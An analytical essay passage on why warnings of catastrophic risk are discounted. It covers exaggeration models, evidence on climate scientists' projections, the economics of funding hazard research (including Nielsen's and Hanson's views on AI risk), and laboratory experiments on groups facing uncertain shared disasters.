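This result fits badly with the idea that funders can only trust extreme warnings. In Kartik's model, a funder can still tell two moderate dangers apart after applying the usual discount. The funder has trouble when several warners all say their danger threatens civilisation, because the one facing the worst danger has few stronger words left to use.

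The model also gives a less extreme result than Colo and Pommey's, in which the expert loses nothing by misstating what she knows and listeners ignore her entirely. If misstatement harms her, listeners can learn some of what she knows.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let volunteers communicate through free messages, by burning money, or both. Senders preferred free messages, which tended to break down only when the two sides' interests moved further apart. Senders with high numbers then began burning money to make their claims credible. A model with lying costs, based on Kartik's, fitted the data best. Similarly, a scientist who resigns from a good job to warn of a risk may be more convincing than one who gives the same warning in a grant application.

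### When a more extreme report persuades less

So far, a sufficiently extreme report has always been enough because the errors followed a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The Goodhart argument depends heavily on this assumption.

Suppose 99% of reports have the ordinary error variance of 1, but 1% are blunders, with an error variance of 100. The blunders could come from a programming mistake, a bad model or a crank. Nobody exaggerates on purpose. The funder knows how common blunders are but can't tell which reports are blunders.

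| Reported severity | Expected severity without blunders | Expected severity with 1% blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

With blunders, expected severity peaks at about 1.9, for a report of around 4.3, and then falls sharply. A report of 6 is more likely to be a blunder than a true account of a terrible danger, so it persuades far less than a report of 3. No report below 202 reaches the funding bar of 2. (The exception at 202 arises because the blunders follow a bell curve too. If errors have a truly heavy tail, meaning that huge ones are not especially rare, expected severity keeps falling towards the average.)

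A society with this problem would dismiss extreme warnings rather than act on them, and it might dismiss them more confidently than it dismissed moderate ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the error. Pushing too hard on a measure is useless for the real goal under the weak form of the law and harmful under the strong form. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that models a measure as the goal plus an independent error, similarly concludes that selecting very hard on the measure is safe when the error has a light tail but unsafe when the tail is heavy. One commenter on the post objected that skilled manipulation would not behave like independent noise. The same objection applies to the table, since a clever exaggerator who knew about it would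 report 4.3 rather than 6.

Extreme reports can also go wrong because they fall outside the range where anyone has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "extremal Goodhart" and give the example of wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Analysts who have estimated the damage from chemical spills for thirty years may be reliable about the next spill, but their record is much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many people an engineered pandemic would kill.

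But severity may also have a heavy tail, which would make extreme warnings more credible. A few wars and pandemics have killed far more people than the typical one. If severity in the original example had fatter, exponential tails and the same variance, the report needed for funding would fall from 4 to about 3.4. If its tail were heavy enough, and errors still followed a bell curve, the discount would shrink towards zero as reports became more extreme. Whether funders should believe an extreme warning therefore depends on whether extreme dangers are more or less common than extreme errors in estimating them, and hardly anyone has the data to tell for a new technology.

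### How moderate reports can regain trust

A second opinion helps a lot in these models. If two specialists with independent errors of variance 1 study each danger, the average of their reports needs to reach only 3 rather than 4, and about three times as many dangers pass. With four specialists, the average needs to reach only 2.5.

Independent reports are even more useful against blunders. A single report of 6 implied an expected severity of 0.34 in the table, but two independent reports of 6 imply about 3.3, because two specialists rarely blunder on the same danger. These benefits depend on independence, so the second report adds very little if both specialists use the same faulty model.

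Scoring forecasts penalizes exaggeration. Under a common rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes an event has a 10% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.09. If she says 50%, it is 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the square of her 0.4 exaggeration. Kartik uses a squared penalty like this as his main example of a cost of lying, so a funder who considers forecasters' scores is in effect raising that cost.

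The rule is weakest for rare catastrophes. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.1% but says 1% has exaggerated tenfold, yet her expected penalty rises by only about 0.00008. She would also have to wait a long time for the result. It may be better to score people on related events that happen often, such as laboratory accidents or yearly sea levels, and use the results to decide whom to trust about the rare ones. If the funder in the earlier example could identify the honest nine-tenths this way, the bar for them would drop from 7 back to 4.

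External checks can remove a bias without punishing anyone, at least in baseball. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a study of 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, which found that umpires slightly favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The bias vanished when a computerised camera system evaluated their calls. Pielke, a long-standing critic of how scientists use extreme climate scenarios, hopes that AI could provide a similar check on scientific assessments. Unlike umpires' calls, however, projections of the climate in 2100 cannot yet be checked against the outcome.

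Review by committee may also introduce its own bias. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. But it concedes that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates, and may lead authors to omit or play down more extreme possibilities.

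### Do experts overstate or understate?

Critics have long accused climate scientists, the best-studied group of warners, of doing what the Goodhart argument predicts and exaggerating to attract media attention and research funding. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with what later happened and concluded that scientists instead tend towards caution, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama".

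Sea level is their strongest case. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature supports them less well. Warming in the 16 years after 1990 was in the upper part of the IPCC's 2001 range, but the IPCC's first report had projected more warming than occurred.

Brysse and colleagues' other evidence comes partly from interviews. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, after its authors decided not to forecast rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the IPCC authors defended this decision as the best judgment possible at the time, and Brysse's team accepts that this may be right. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that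 scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones.

They trace the habit to scientific norms of restraint and to fear of attack (experiments on groups have since found a similar fear of blame). Their main example of such an attack followed a warning in February 1992, when NASA scientists said that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The scientists had measured levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that signals ozone loss, far above normal. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles needed for ozone loss didn't form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said that the agency wouldn't issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

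In the model's terms, the 1992 warning contained an honest error, and its critics treated it as strategic exaggeration. The agency then set a higher threshold for issuing warnings. This leads to the pattern the Goodhart argument describes, but by a different route, because moderate warnings go missing when scientists withhold them. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to those in some Antarctic years.

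Brysse and colleagues reviewed only a few retrospective studies, several of which used overlapping data, and they acknowledge that these cover a small part of climate science. Later commentators disagree about how far the pattern extends. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* repeats the claim of underestimation for ice, sea level and ocean temperature. When a newspaper article made a broader version of the claim, a climate researcher reviewing it for Science Feedback objected that scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate denial, considers the IPCC's mid-range forecasts highly accurate but says IPCC reports often understate the high-end risks.

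The most direct challenge comes from Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026). In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, they used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. They compared each technical summary with the shorter summary for policymakers, which lead authors and governments produce together, and then with the news coverage. At both stages, the claims moved towards the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts. The summary writers and journalists mostly did this by emphasising the higher figures in a range.

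The shift is fairly small. Pielke reports that the policymakers' summaries moved by 4% to 13% of the largest shift the scale allows, depending on the assessment, and that the media added another 5% to 9%. On a scale from −2 to +2, a 13% shift would result if about a quarter of claims moved up by one point and the rest stayed the same. The paper is a preprint and Pielke calls the findings preliminary, but he thinks they comprehensively refute Brysse and colleagues.

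The two studies don't conflict, because they measure different things. Brysse and colleagues mainly compare projections with what actually happened, and Galiani and colleagues compare a summary with the longer document behind it. Scientists could leave a danger out of their projections and then emphasise the upper end of what remained. The 2007 assessment may be an example, since its sea-level range left out rapid changes in the ice sheets and it had the largest upward shift between the two summaries. A summary that emphasises the upper end could even be closer to the truth if the technical estimates are too low.

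*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) analyses 1.1 million pairs of scientific findings and news reports. Journalists tended to tone down findings from a paper's abstract and overstate those from its limitations section, where scientists discuss their doubts.

None of this work covers the people who gain most from raising alarm, such as campaign groups seeking donations or researchers writing grant applications. IPCC authors have scientific reputations to protect, so under Kartik's model they would exaggerate little. The evidence still counts against discounting everyone's warnings by the same amount.

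In May 2026, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, several American outlets treated the news that one high-emissions scenario had become less plausible as a reason to dismiss climate warnings in general. Media Matters campaigns against such outlets, so its examples are unlikely to be a neutral selection. *National Review* conceded that the change could be seen as justifying current climate policy, but still complained of an extreme agenda.

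A funder that discounts warnings in the wrong direction can wait for a much more extreme warning than it needs. Suppose that, in the earlier example with an error variance of 1, cautious scientists subtract 1 from every report but the funder believes they add 2. The funder should act on any report of 3 or more, but it waits for a 6. At a report of 6, the expected severity is 3.5, although the funder meant to act at 2.

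## The economics of looking for dangers

In the Goodhart models, a second independent opinion made moderate warnings much more credible. But whoever pays for that opinion usually gets only a small part of the benefit.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a new chemical has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause 1,000 in harm, which society could prevent by spending 50. Without more information, society shouldn't buy the protection, because the expected harm is only 20. A perfect study would let society spend the 50 only in the 2% of cases where the danger is real. That would cut its expected cost from 20 to 1, so the study is worth 19. Economists call this the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

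At a price of 2, the study is well worth buying if society always acts on its findings. If society acts on them only one time in ten, perhaps because ministers never hear of them, the study is worth 1.9 and nobody should buy it. The study also goes unbought if society always acts but ten states share the benefit equally and each decides alone. Each would gain 1.9 from a study that costs 2, so each leaves it to the others.

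A study's value also depends on how likely people already think the danger is. If they put the chance at 0.2%, a perfect study is worth only 1.9. Its value peaks at 47.5 when the chance is 5%, where buying protection and going without it look equally good. Above 5%, society would buy the protection anyway, so the study can only save it from buying unnecessarily. At 50%, the study is worth 25. Studies are most useful for moderate warnings, which a society with a high funding bar ignores.

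### Why finders go unpaid

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the standard account of why markets produce too little knowledge. Information costs very little to pass on, so society does best if everyone who can use it gets it free, but then its producer earns nothing. If she tries to sell it, her first customer can copy it. Customers also can't tell what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

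Arrow was writing about inventions, and information about dangers is even harder to sell. An inventor can patent a new alloy or use it secretly in her own factory, but nobody can patent the fact that a solvent causes cancer. If a consultant offers to sell a company the details of an unnamed danger in its product, the offer will sound like blackmail.

Arrow suggested that buyers who can't judge a piece of information might go by what similar information has been worth in the past. Past value is a poor guide to rare dangers. Ten studies like the one in the example, each worth nearly ten times its price, have an 82% chance of finding no danger. A budget officer who had seen all ten find nothing could easily conclude that an eleventh would be a waste of money.

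### Firms that would rather not know

The manufacturer seems a natural party to pay for the study, since it knows what is in the product and doesn't need to negotiate with nine other states. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the law gives firms a reason to do so. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise his answer in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and its incentive to learn about the risk matches society's. The study in the example would therefore be worth 19 to the firm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, and whether its incentive matches society's depends on the details of the rule.

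Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell wrongly assumes victims can get their evidence from someone other than the manufacturer. American courts require people who sue over a slow-acting poison to produce research showing that it can cause injuries like theirs. Often only the manufacturer can do that research, so a firm that does none can generally avoid liability.

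Suppose the victims of an unstudied chemical can prove their case only one time in ten, so the firm's expected liability is 2 rather than 20. The study would cut the firm's expected cost to 1, so it is worth only 1 to the firm but 19 to society. Now suppose the firm has sold the chemical for decades and the harm has already happened. The study can no longer prevent the harm, but it could give the victims their proof and raise the firm's expected liability from 2 to 20. The firm would pay up to 18 to prevent the study.

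Wagner's evidence comes largely from a 1984 survey by the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science. The survey found no toxicity information on about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals. The figure was 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, which generally needed testing and approval. (A footnote in Wagner's article implies a much wider gap, but it doesn't match the article's chart.) Regulation may not explain the whole difference, because drugs and pesticides are designed to affect living things and firms would probably test them more anyway. But among the unregulated chemicals, firms had tested those made in large quantities no more often than the rest. If firms had tested where the information was most valuable, they should have started with the chemicals that the most people encountered.

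These figures are out of date, and Congress overhauled the main chemicals law in 2016. But the incentive remains wherever victims need evidence that only the firm can produce. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2023) describes a "playbook" that companies have used to manipulate the scientific record on their products. Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, firms also invest in discrediting public research.

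### How a high bar discourages search

The perfect study in the example settles the question, so even a government that demands strong evidence might act on it. But real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study detects 90% of real dangers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless chemicals. An alarm then raises the chance that the chemical is dangerous from 2% to about 16%. The expected harm rises to 155, three times the cost of protection, so society should act. If society acts on alarms, the study is worth 12.2. If it pays for protection only when danger is more likely than not, even an alarm won't lead to action, so the study is worth nothing.

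Few people will pay for studies that check risk estimates, so most warnings will rest on a single unchecked estimate. Funders are right to discount such warnings heavily, and because so many warnings are unreliable, they continue to respond only to extreme ones. That gives people little reason to pay for checks, so the problem persists even though everyone behaves sensibly given what everyone else does.

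American chemicals law contained something like this loop. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a manufacturer to test a chemical, the agency had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people might be substantially exposed to it. But risk was hard to show without tests. Wagner, who uses the term "ignorance equilibrium", cites a government audit that found that by 1989 the EPA had received complete test data on only six chemicals and hadn't finished assessing any of them. Boyd (2024), in *How Environmental Law Created a World Awash in Toxic Chemicals*, likewise blames the rule that government must demonstrate a significant risk before it regulates, which he thinks allowed wilful ignorance.

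A funder willing to pay for a second study can break the loop without lowering the threshold for action. If a second, independent study of the same quality also raises the alarm, the chance of danger rises to 62%, which is enough for a society that acts only on probable dangers. The two studies together are worth 14.9. At 2 per study, their expected cost is just over 2.2, because the second is needed only if the first raises an alarm, which happens about 12% of the time. But a funder who can afford only one study, and doubts that anyone will pay for the next, has no reason to fund the first.

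### Worst cases and likely cases

Many researchers study climate change, but Sharpe and Shuckburgh argue in Research Professional News that most of them start by asking what is most likely to happen. In their view, people assessing risk should start with the worst that could happen and then ask how likely it is.

Sharpe and Shuckburgh give the example of a sea-level rise too large for London to adapt to, which one study puts at five metres. They take the IPCC's 2021 assessment to mean that the sea could conceivably rise that far within 150 years. One of them worked on climate change in the British government for ten years without meeting a minister or senior official who knew the five-metre figure. They also cite a study suggesting that 2.5°C of warming might expose tens of millions of people to heat and humidity that would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. Researchers have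 studied this danger much less than gradual increases in heat deaths and lost working time.

Research on extreme outcomes can be more useful than research on likely ones. A more precise estimate of the most likely sea level in 2050 may not change any decision about London's defences, while a better estimate of the chance of five metres could. However, the London study had already been done, and officials hadn't heard of it. More research of the same kind would be of little use if it didn't reach them either. Worst-case estimates also tend to have the largest errors, so working out how likely the worst case is matters as much as identifying it.

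### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

For some dangers, money can't easily buy better evidence. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to settle whether AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The first two also apply to other extreme dangers. Publishing a detailed scenario could help somebody carry it out, and a fully convincing argument would probably lead people to avert the disaster. The third is that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, then by definition finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so nobody can describe the routes that only a superhuman system could find.

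Nielsen points out that these obstacles would exist even if the fears were "total baloney", and that they hinder good arguments against the risk as well as for it. The lack of a convincing scenario is therefore weak evidence of safety, but the paradoxes aren't evidence of danger. He thinks the paradoxes help explain why people so often fall back on "vibe and tribe".

The paradoxes also make search harder to fund. If researchers keep dangerous details secret, outsiders can't check their findings, which brings back the problem of noise. And if good warnings lead people to avert disasters, the warnings will look like false alarms afterwards, so a funder who goes by past experience will undervalue the next study. The paradoxes interfere less with tests of existing AI systems, because a researcher can measure what a system does without publishing instructions for causing extinction, but such tests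 are weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

If the evidence is so hard to get now, it may be better to look for it later, as Robin Hanson argues in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson assumes that AI will develop like earlier broad technologies such as energy and transport. He expects many competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability, the systems to improve gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but societies already have ways to guard against managers and generals who stage coups. Hanson thinks liability insurance is enough where a loss of control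 could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes.

On this view, early work on controlling AI is poor value. Knowing in detail how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it, and in 2022 nobody had those details for AI that could run an army. Money invested now will also pay for more analysis later. At a 5% annual return after inflation, the price of one study today would buy more than two and a half in 20 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson had argued for waiting, as a general rule, until a problem appears in substantial form, unless there is a good argument that it is an exception.

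Hanson considers one exception, a sudden leap in which one system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has predicted. Hanson thinks this would require progress to come in much larger jumps than it has in past innovation, including in AI. A commenter on *Linkpost* (2022), a forum thread about the post, complained that Hanson gave his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. That seems a little unfair, since Hanson does respond to Yudkowsky, but his response relies heavily on the past being a good guide.

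Hanson wrote five months before ChatGPT's release, so his description of AI as a minor part of the economy is out of date. His reasoning about delay doesn't depend on that description, and by his own rule the case for waiting weakens as concrete failures appear.

The reasoning is sound if evidence will arrive in time. Suppose the chance that the chemical is dangerous is 10% instead of 2%, so that protection is worth buying at once for 50. If society waits, its expected cost is 5 if it learns the truth before the harm occurs and 100 if it learns too late. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning in time is above about 53%.

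One reply is that this can justify delaying expensive protection but not search, because waiting helps only if information arrives, and search is how people get it. Hanson's post suggests in response that people also get information free by using a technology, and that a study done too early may not settle anything. Both points lower the study's value in the original 2% example. If there is an even chance that experience would reveal the danger in time anyway, a perfect study is worth 9.5 instead of 19. If the study also has only a one in five chance of settling the question, it is worth 1.9, again just below its price.

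So the reply works for some dangers but not others. It works well for toxic chemicals because useful tests already exist, and because cancers can appear decades after exposure, so people learn of the danger far too late if they rely on experience. In the 1980s, the American government's animal cancer studies took about six to eight years per chemical, so a government that waited for alarming signs before starting one would have had to wait several more years for the results.

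For AI, Hanson's argument is much stronger against designing controls for systems that nobody has built than against measuring how existing systems are changing. He assumes that progress will be gradual, and cheap measurements could show whether it is. He also says he doesn't mind groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. His main complaint is that so many people who care about the long term treat a sudden leap as their default scenario.

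Hanson also says that far more resources are available to advocates of AI risk than to sceptics. If he is right, society is missing out on valuable reassurance. When the chance of danger is 10%, a perfect study is worth 45, because nine times in ten it shows that nobody needs to buy protection.

### What each remedy repairs

Publicly funding hazard research addresses free riding. An agency acting for all ten states would count the full 19 and buy the study, much as a government might pay for an asteroid survey. But agencies run short of money and information. By 1987 the American government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated. The NRC had to leave some chemicals out of its survey because it couldn't establish what was in them.

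Mandatory testing stops firms from gaining by staying ignorant, at least about the dangers that regulators think to cover. It doesn't guarantee good tests, and the NRC judged about a third of the existing studies on unregulated chemicals inadequate. Requiring firms to disclose what they know is no substitute for requiring tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) shows that a duty to disclose can lead firms to learn less, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect.

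Liability can make it expensive for manufacturers not to look for dangers if courts shift the burden of proof. Wagner proposes that courts presume a product caused the injury if its maker skipped a minimal set of tests, and protect makers that tested thoroughly. Her suggested minimum for cancer is a cheap bacterial test that may miss more than half of the substances that cause cancer in rodents. But a test that missed half of all real dangers would still be worth 9.5 in the original example if it gave no false alarms. Lin (2010) goes further in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* and proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to show an injury first.

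All liability rules work poorly when harms are very large. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the "judgment-proof problem", which arises when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might do. If the firm in the example has assets of 100, it can't lose more than that, so the study is worth just 1 to it even if its victims are certain to win in court.

Insurance can help with free riding, since a company that insures all ten potential victims would gain from protecting them all. But Arrow notes that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that insurance can also give a firm a reason not to learn about its risks. A firm that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can insure at an average price, while one that finds out might face a much higher premium. Insurers could counter this by requiring tests. But insurers also have limited assets,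 so Hanson's reliance on liability insurance works better for a car crash than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer.

Prizes reward people who find dangers, and sponsors don't have to guess what the information is worth because they pay only after seeing the result. Software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. A prize for dangers alone would encourage exaggeration and leave nobody to show that a technology is safe, so sponsors would need to check the claims and reward reassuring results too.

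Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would let people who investigate dangers profit from their findings without having to persuade an official. Arrow describes insurance and company shares as similar bets. A market would also produce a public estimate of the danger. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct, and research into other rare and distant dangers would earn little. If a contract pays $100 and traders put the probability of the event at 2%, someone who has proved the danger unreal can make at most $2 per contract by betting against it, perhaps after waiting for decades.

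A government could also commit, before a study begins, to release the money for protection if the result passes an agreed level. Unlike the other remedies, this would oblige it to act on what it learns. In the original example, raising the chance of action from one in ten to two in ten would double the value of the study to 3.8 and make it worth buying.

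## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared danger

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested how likely a shared loss has to be before groups of six students will pay to avert it. Each student started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, which they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each probability.

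| Stated chance of loss | Kept by each player if all pay €20 | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

Protection was so expensive in this experiment that a sensible group would also have waited for an extreme warning, as the two middle columns show. The results therefore support the claim that groups act only on such warnings less strongly than they appear to. At a 10% risk, reaching the target would have left each player €16 worse off on average, so the ten groups that missed it were right not to pay enough, and would have done better to pay nothing. At 50%, there was nothing to gain by reaching it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tests language models in the same kind of game, also gives 50% as the risk above which reaching the target is the best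 choice.

A lower target would have been a better test. If the group had needed only €30, or €5 each, it should have paid whenever the probability of loss was above 12.5%, so failing to reach the target at 50% would have been a mistake.

The failures at 90% risk are harder to justify, because players in a successful group kept five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid. Half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. Free riding doesn't explain this well, since a player who expected the others to contribute €100 in total did better by adding the last €20 than by keeping it. The problem was that players couldn't be sure what the others would do.

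### How uncertain can the threshold be?

These students knew exactly how much money was enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) made that amount progressively more uncertain to test the prediction from Barrett's treaty model that coordination collapses when the danger threshold is too uncertain.

In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game once for money in groups of ten. Each player could give up to ten cheap poker chips, at 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group gave too few, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the players told each other what the group should aim for and how much they planned to give, but neither statement was binding.

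In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. In the others, after everyone had chosen, a computer drew the number at random from a range centred on 150.

If the range is 140 to 160 and the group plans to give 160, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes 5 cents. The missing chip also raises the chance of disaster by 1 in 20, which costs him 75 cents on average, so he comes out 20 cents ahead. If the range is 145 to 155 and the group plans to give 155, holding back a chip raises the chance by 1 in 10 and costs him €1.50 on average, so he does better to give it. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate that holding back a chip becomes profitable when the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

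The game's rules also determine how large the loss must be for full protection to be worthwhile, both for the group and for a player acting alone. The actual loss was always €15.

| Chips needed | Group's bar (loss per player) | Single player's bar | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €2.50 | €5.25 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €2.75 | €9.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
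| 140 to 160 | €3.00 | €19.00 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €3.25 | €28.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €5.00 | €95.00 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted it would. When the threshold range was 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided the disaster. Those groups could have guaranteed their safety by contributing one extra expensive chip per player compared with the groups that knew the threshold. After the 5-cent payments, this would have cost each player 50 cents and prevented a loss of €15.

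The players also had about as extreme a warning as anyone could give, because they knew that disaster was certain if they gave fewer than 140 chips and how much money they would lose. In theory, a graver warning could still have worked. A loss of €20 would have been enough in this game, though with a range of 100 to 200 it would have taken more than €95. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't vary the loss in this experiment, so nobody knows whether real players would have responded to a larger one.

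Uncertainty about the damage harms coordination much less than uncertainty about the threshold, as Barrett's model predicts. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an experiment in which groups that knew the threshold coordinated well even when they were unsure how much they would lose by crossing it.

### A better estimate halfway through

Real warnings usually improve over time. Barrett and Dannenberg's players made one decision based on one range, so they never delayed action and then received a more precise warning. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) added this sequence.

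In one experiment, 240 people at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six. Each person started with $40, and there were ten rounds of payments, as in the 2008 game. A group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest were told that it could be anything from $0 to $240, but in round six most of them unexpectedly received a narrower range, which was $84 to $156 for ten groups and $108 to $132 for another ten.

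| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning removed 70% of the uncertainty about the threshold but did not make the groups safer, partly because ruling out the lowest thresholds reduced the chance that a given contribution would be enough. A group that had paid $109, for example, had a 45% chance of meeting a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only about a 35% chance after the warning. The groups did not increase their contributions enough to make up for this drop.

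The sharper warning immediately and clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster is less certain, because with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 42% to 61% could be luck. Even the better-informed groups mostly aimed for the middle of the range. Paying $132, or $22 per person, would have made a group completely safe. Only two of the ten groups did so, although the average group was already paying more than $20 per person.

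In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, groups with no better estimate of the threshold did far better than Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with the widest range of possible thresholds, which had almost no chance of avoiding disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues find this surprising because their own range was wider. A likely explanation is that their range started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, while in the German game the first 100 chips had no effect on it.

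Nine of the ten Australian groups that knew the threshold reached the $120 target, compared with five of ten in the 2008 experiment. The two games were nearly the same, with the same expected loss for missing the target, but the Australian players could propose a target and pledge payments in rounds one and six. The comparison is only suggestive, because the players came from different countries and the experiments were 17 years apart, but a few unenforceable proposals and pledges may help groups considerably.

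### Disasters that keep coming back

In all these games, disaster could strike only once, at the end, but in *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) it could strike repeatedly. The 884 participants, in Sweden and the Philippines, played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, each player divided 20 units between themselves and a common pot, which grew by 60% before being shared. A check might then follow, and if the group had put fewer than 60 of its 80 units into the pot, everyone lost everything they had earned so far.

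People gave about as much when the chance of a check was 10% per round as when it was 40%. In extra sessions in Sweden, they gave more at 70%, but no more than that at 100%. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson suspect that people sort probabilities into rough categories. If so, raising a warning's stated probability from 10% to 40% may have no effect, while raising it from 40% to 70% does.

This is some of the best evidence that a moderate warning can be enough, because even when the chance of a check was 10% per round, contributions were well above those of a control group that faced no disasters. However, 10% per round isn't very moderate, because it makes at least one check 88% likely over 20 rounds. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be, but they could tell that the danger would keep returning and that they had more to lose each time.

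The accumulating losses may also explain a result that seems to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg. Groups gave more when the required amount could be anywhere from 50 to 70 units than when it was known to be 60. A player who held back one unit gained 0.6 of a unit, but by the second round this could already reduce his earnings by about twice that on average, because he was risking everything he had earned. The stakes were high enough that players still had reason to contribute despite the wide range.

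Swedish players gave significantly more than the control group before the first check, when the danger had not yet struck, so the warning alone was enough to raise their contributions. Filipino players, who live with far more natural disasters, gave more only after the checks began.

Even after groups failed a check and suffered harm, their contributions stayed the same in the next round and rose only in the one after. Groups that had missed the threshold by 10% or less cut their contributions sharply at first. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a disaster is less likely if one has just happened.

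### Unequal players, pledges and private shelters

Waichman (2019) found that groups whose members stood to lose different amounts avoided disaster more often than groups of identical players, as the coordination models predicted. Differences in wealth had no significant effect, alone or combined with unequal losses.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reran the 2008 game with a 90% chance of loss, and in some groups the players started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60. In those groups, poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones.

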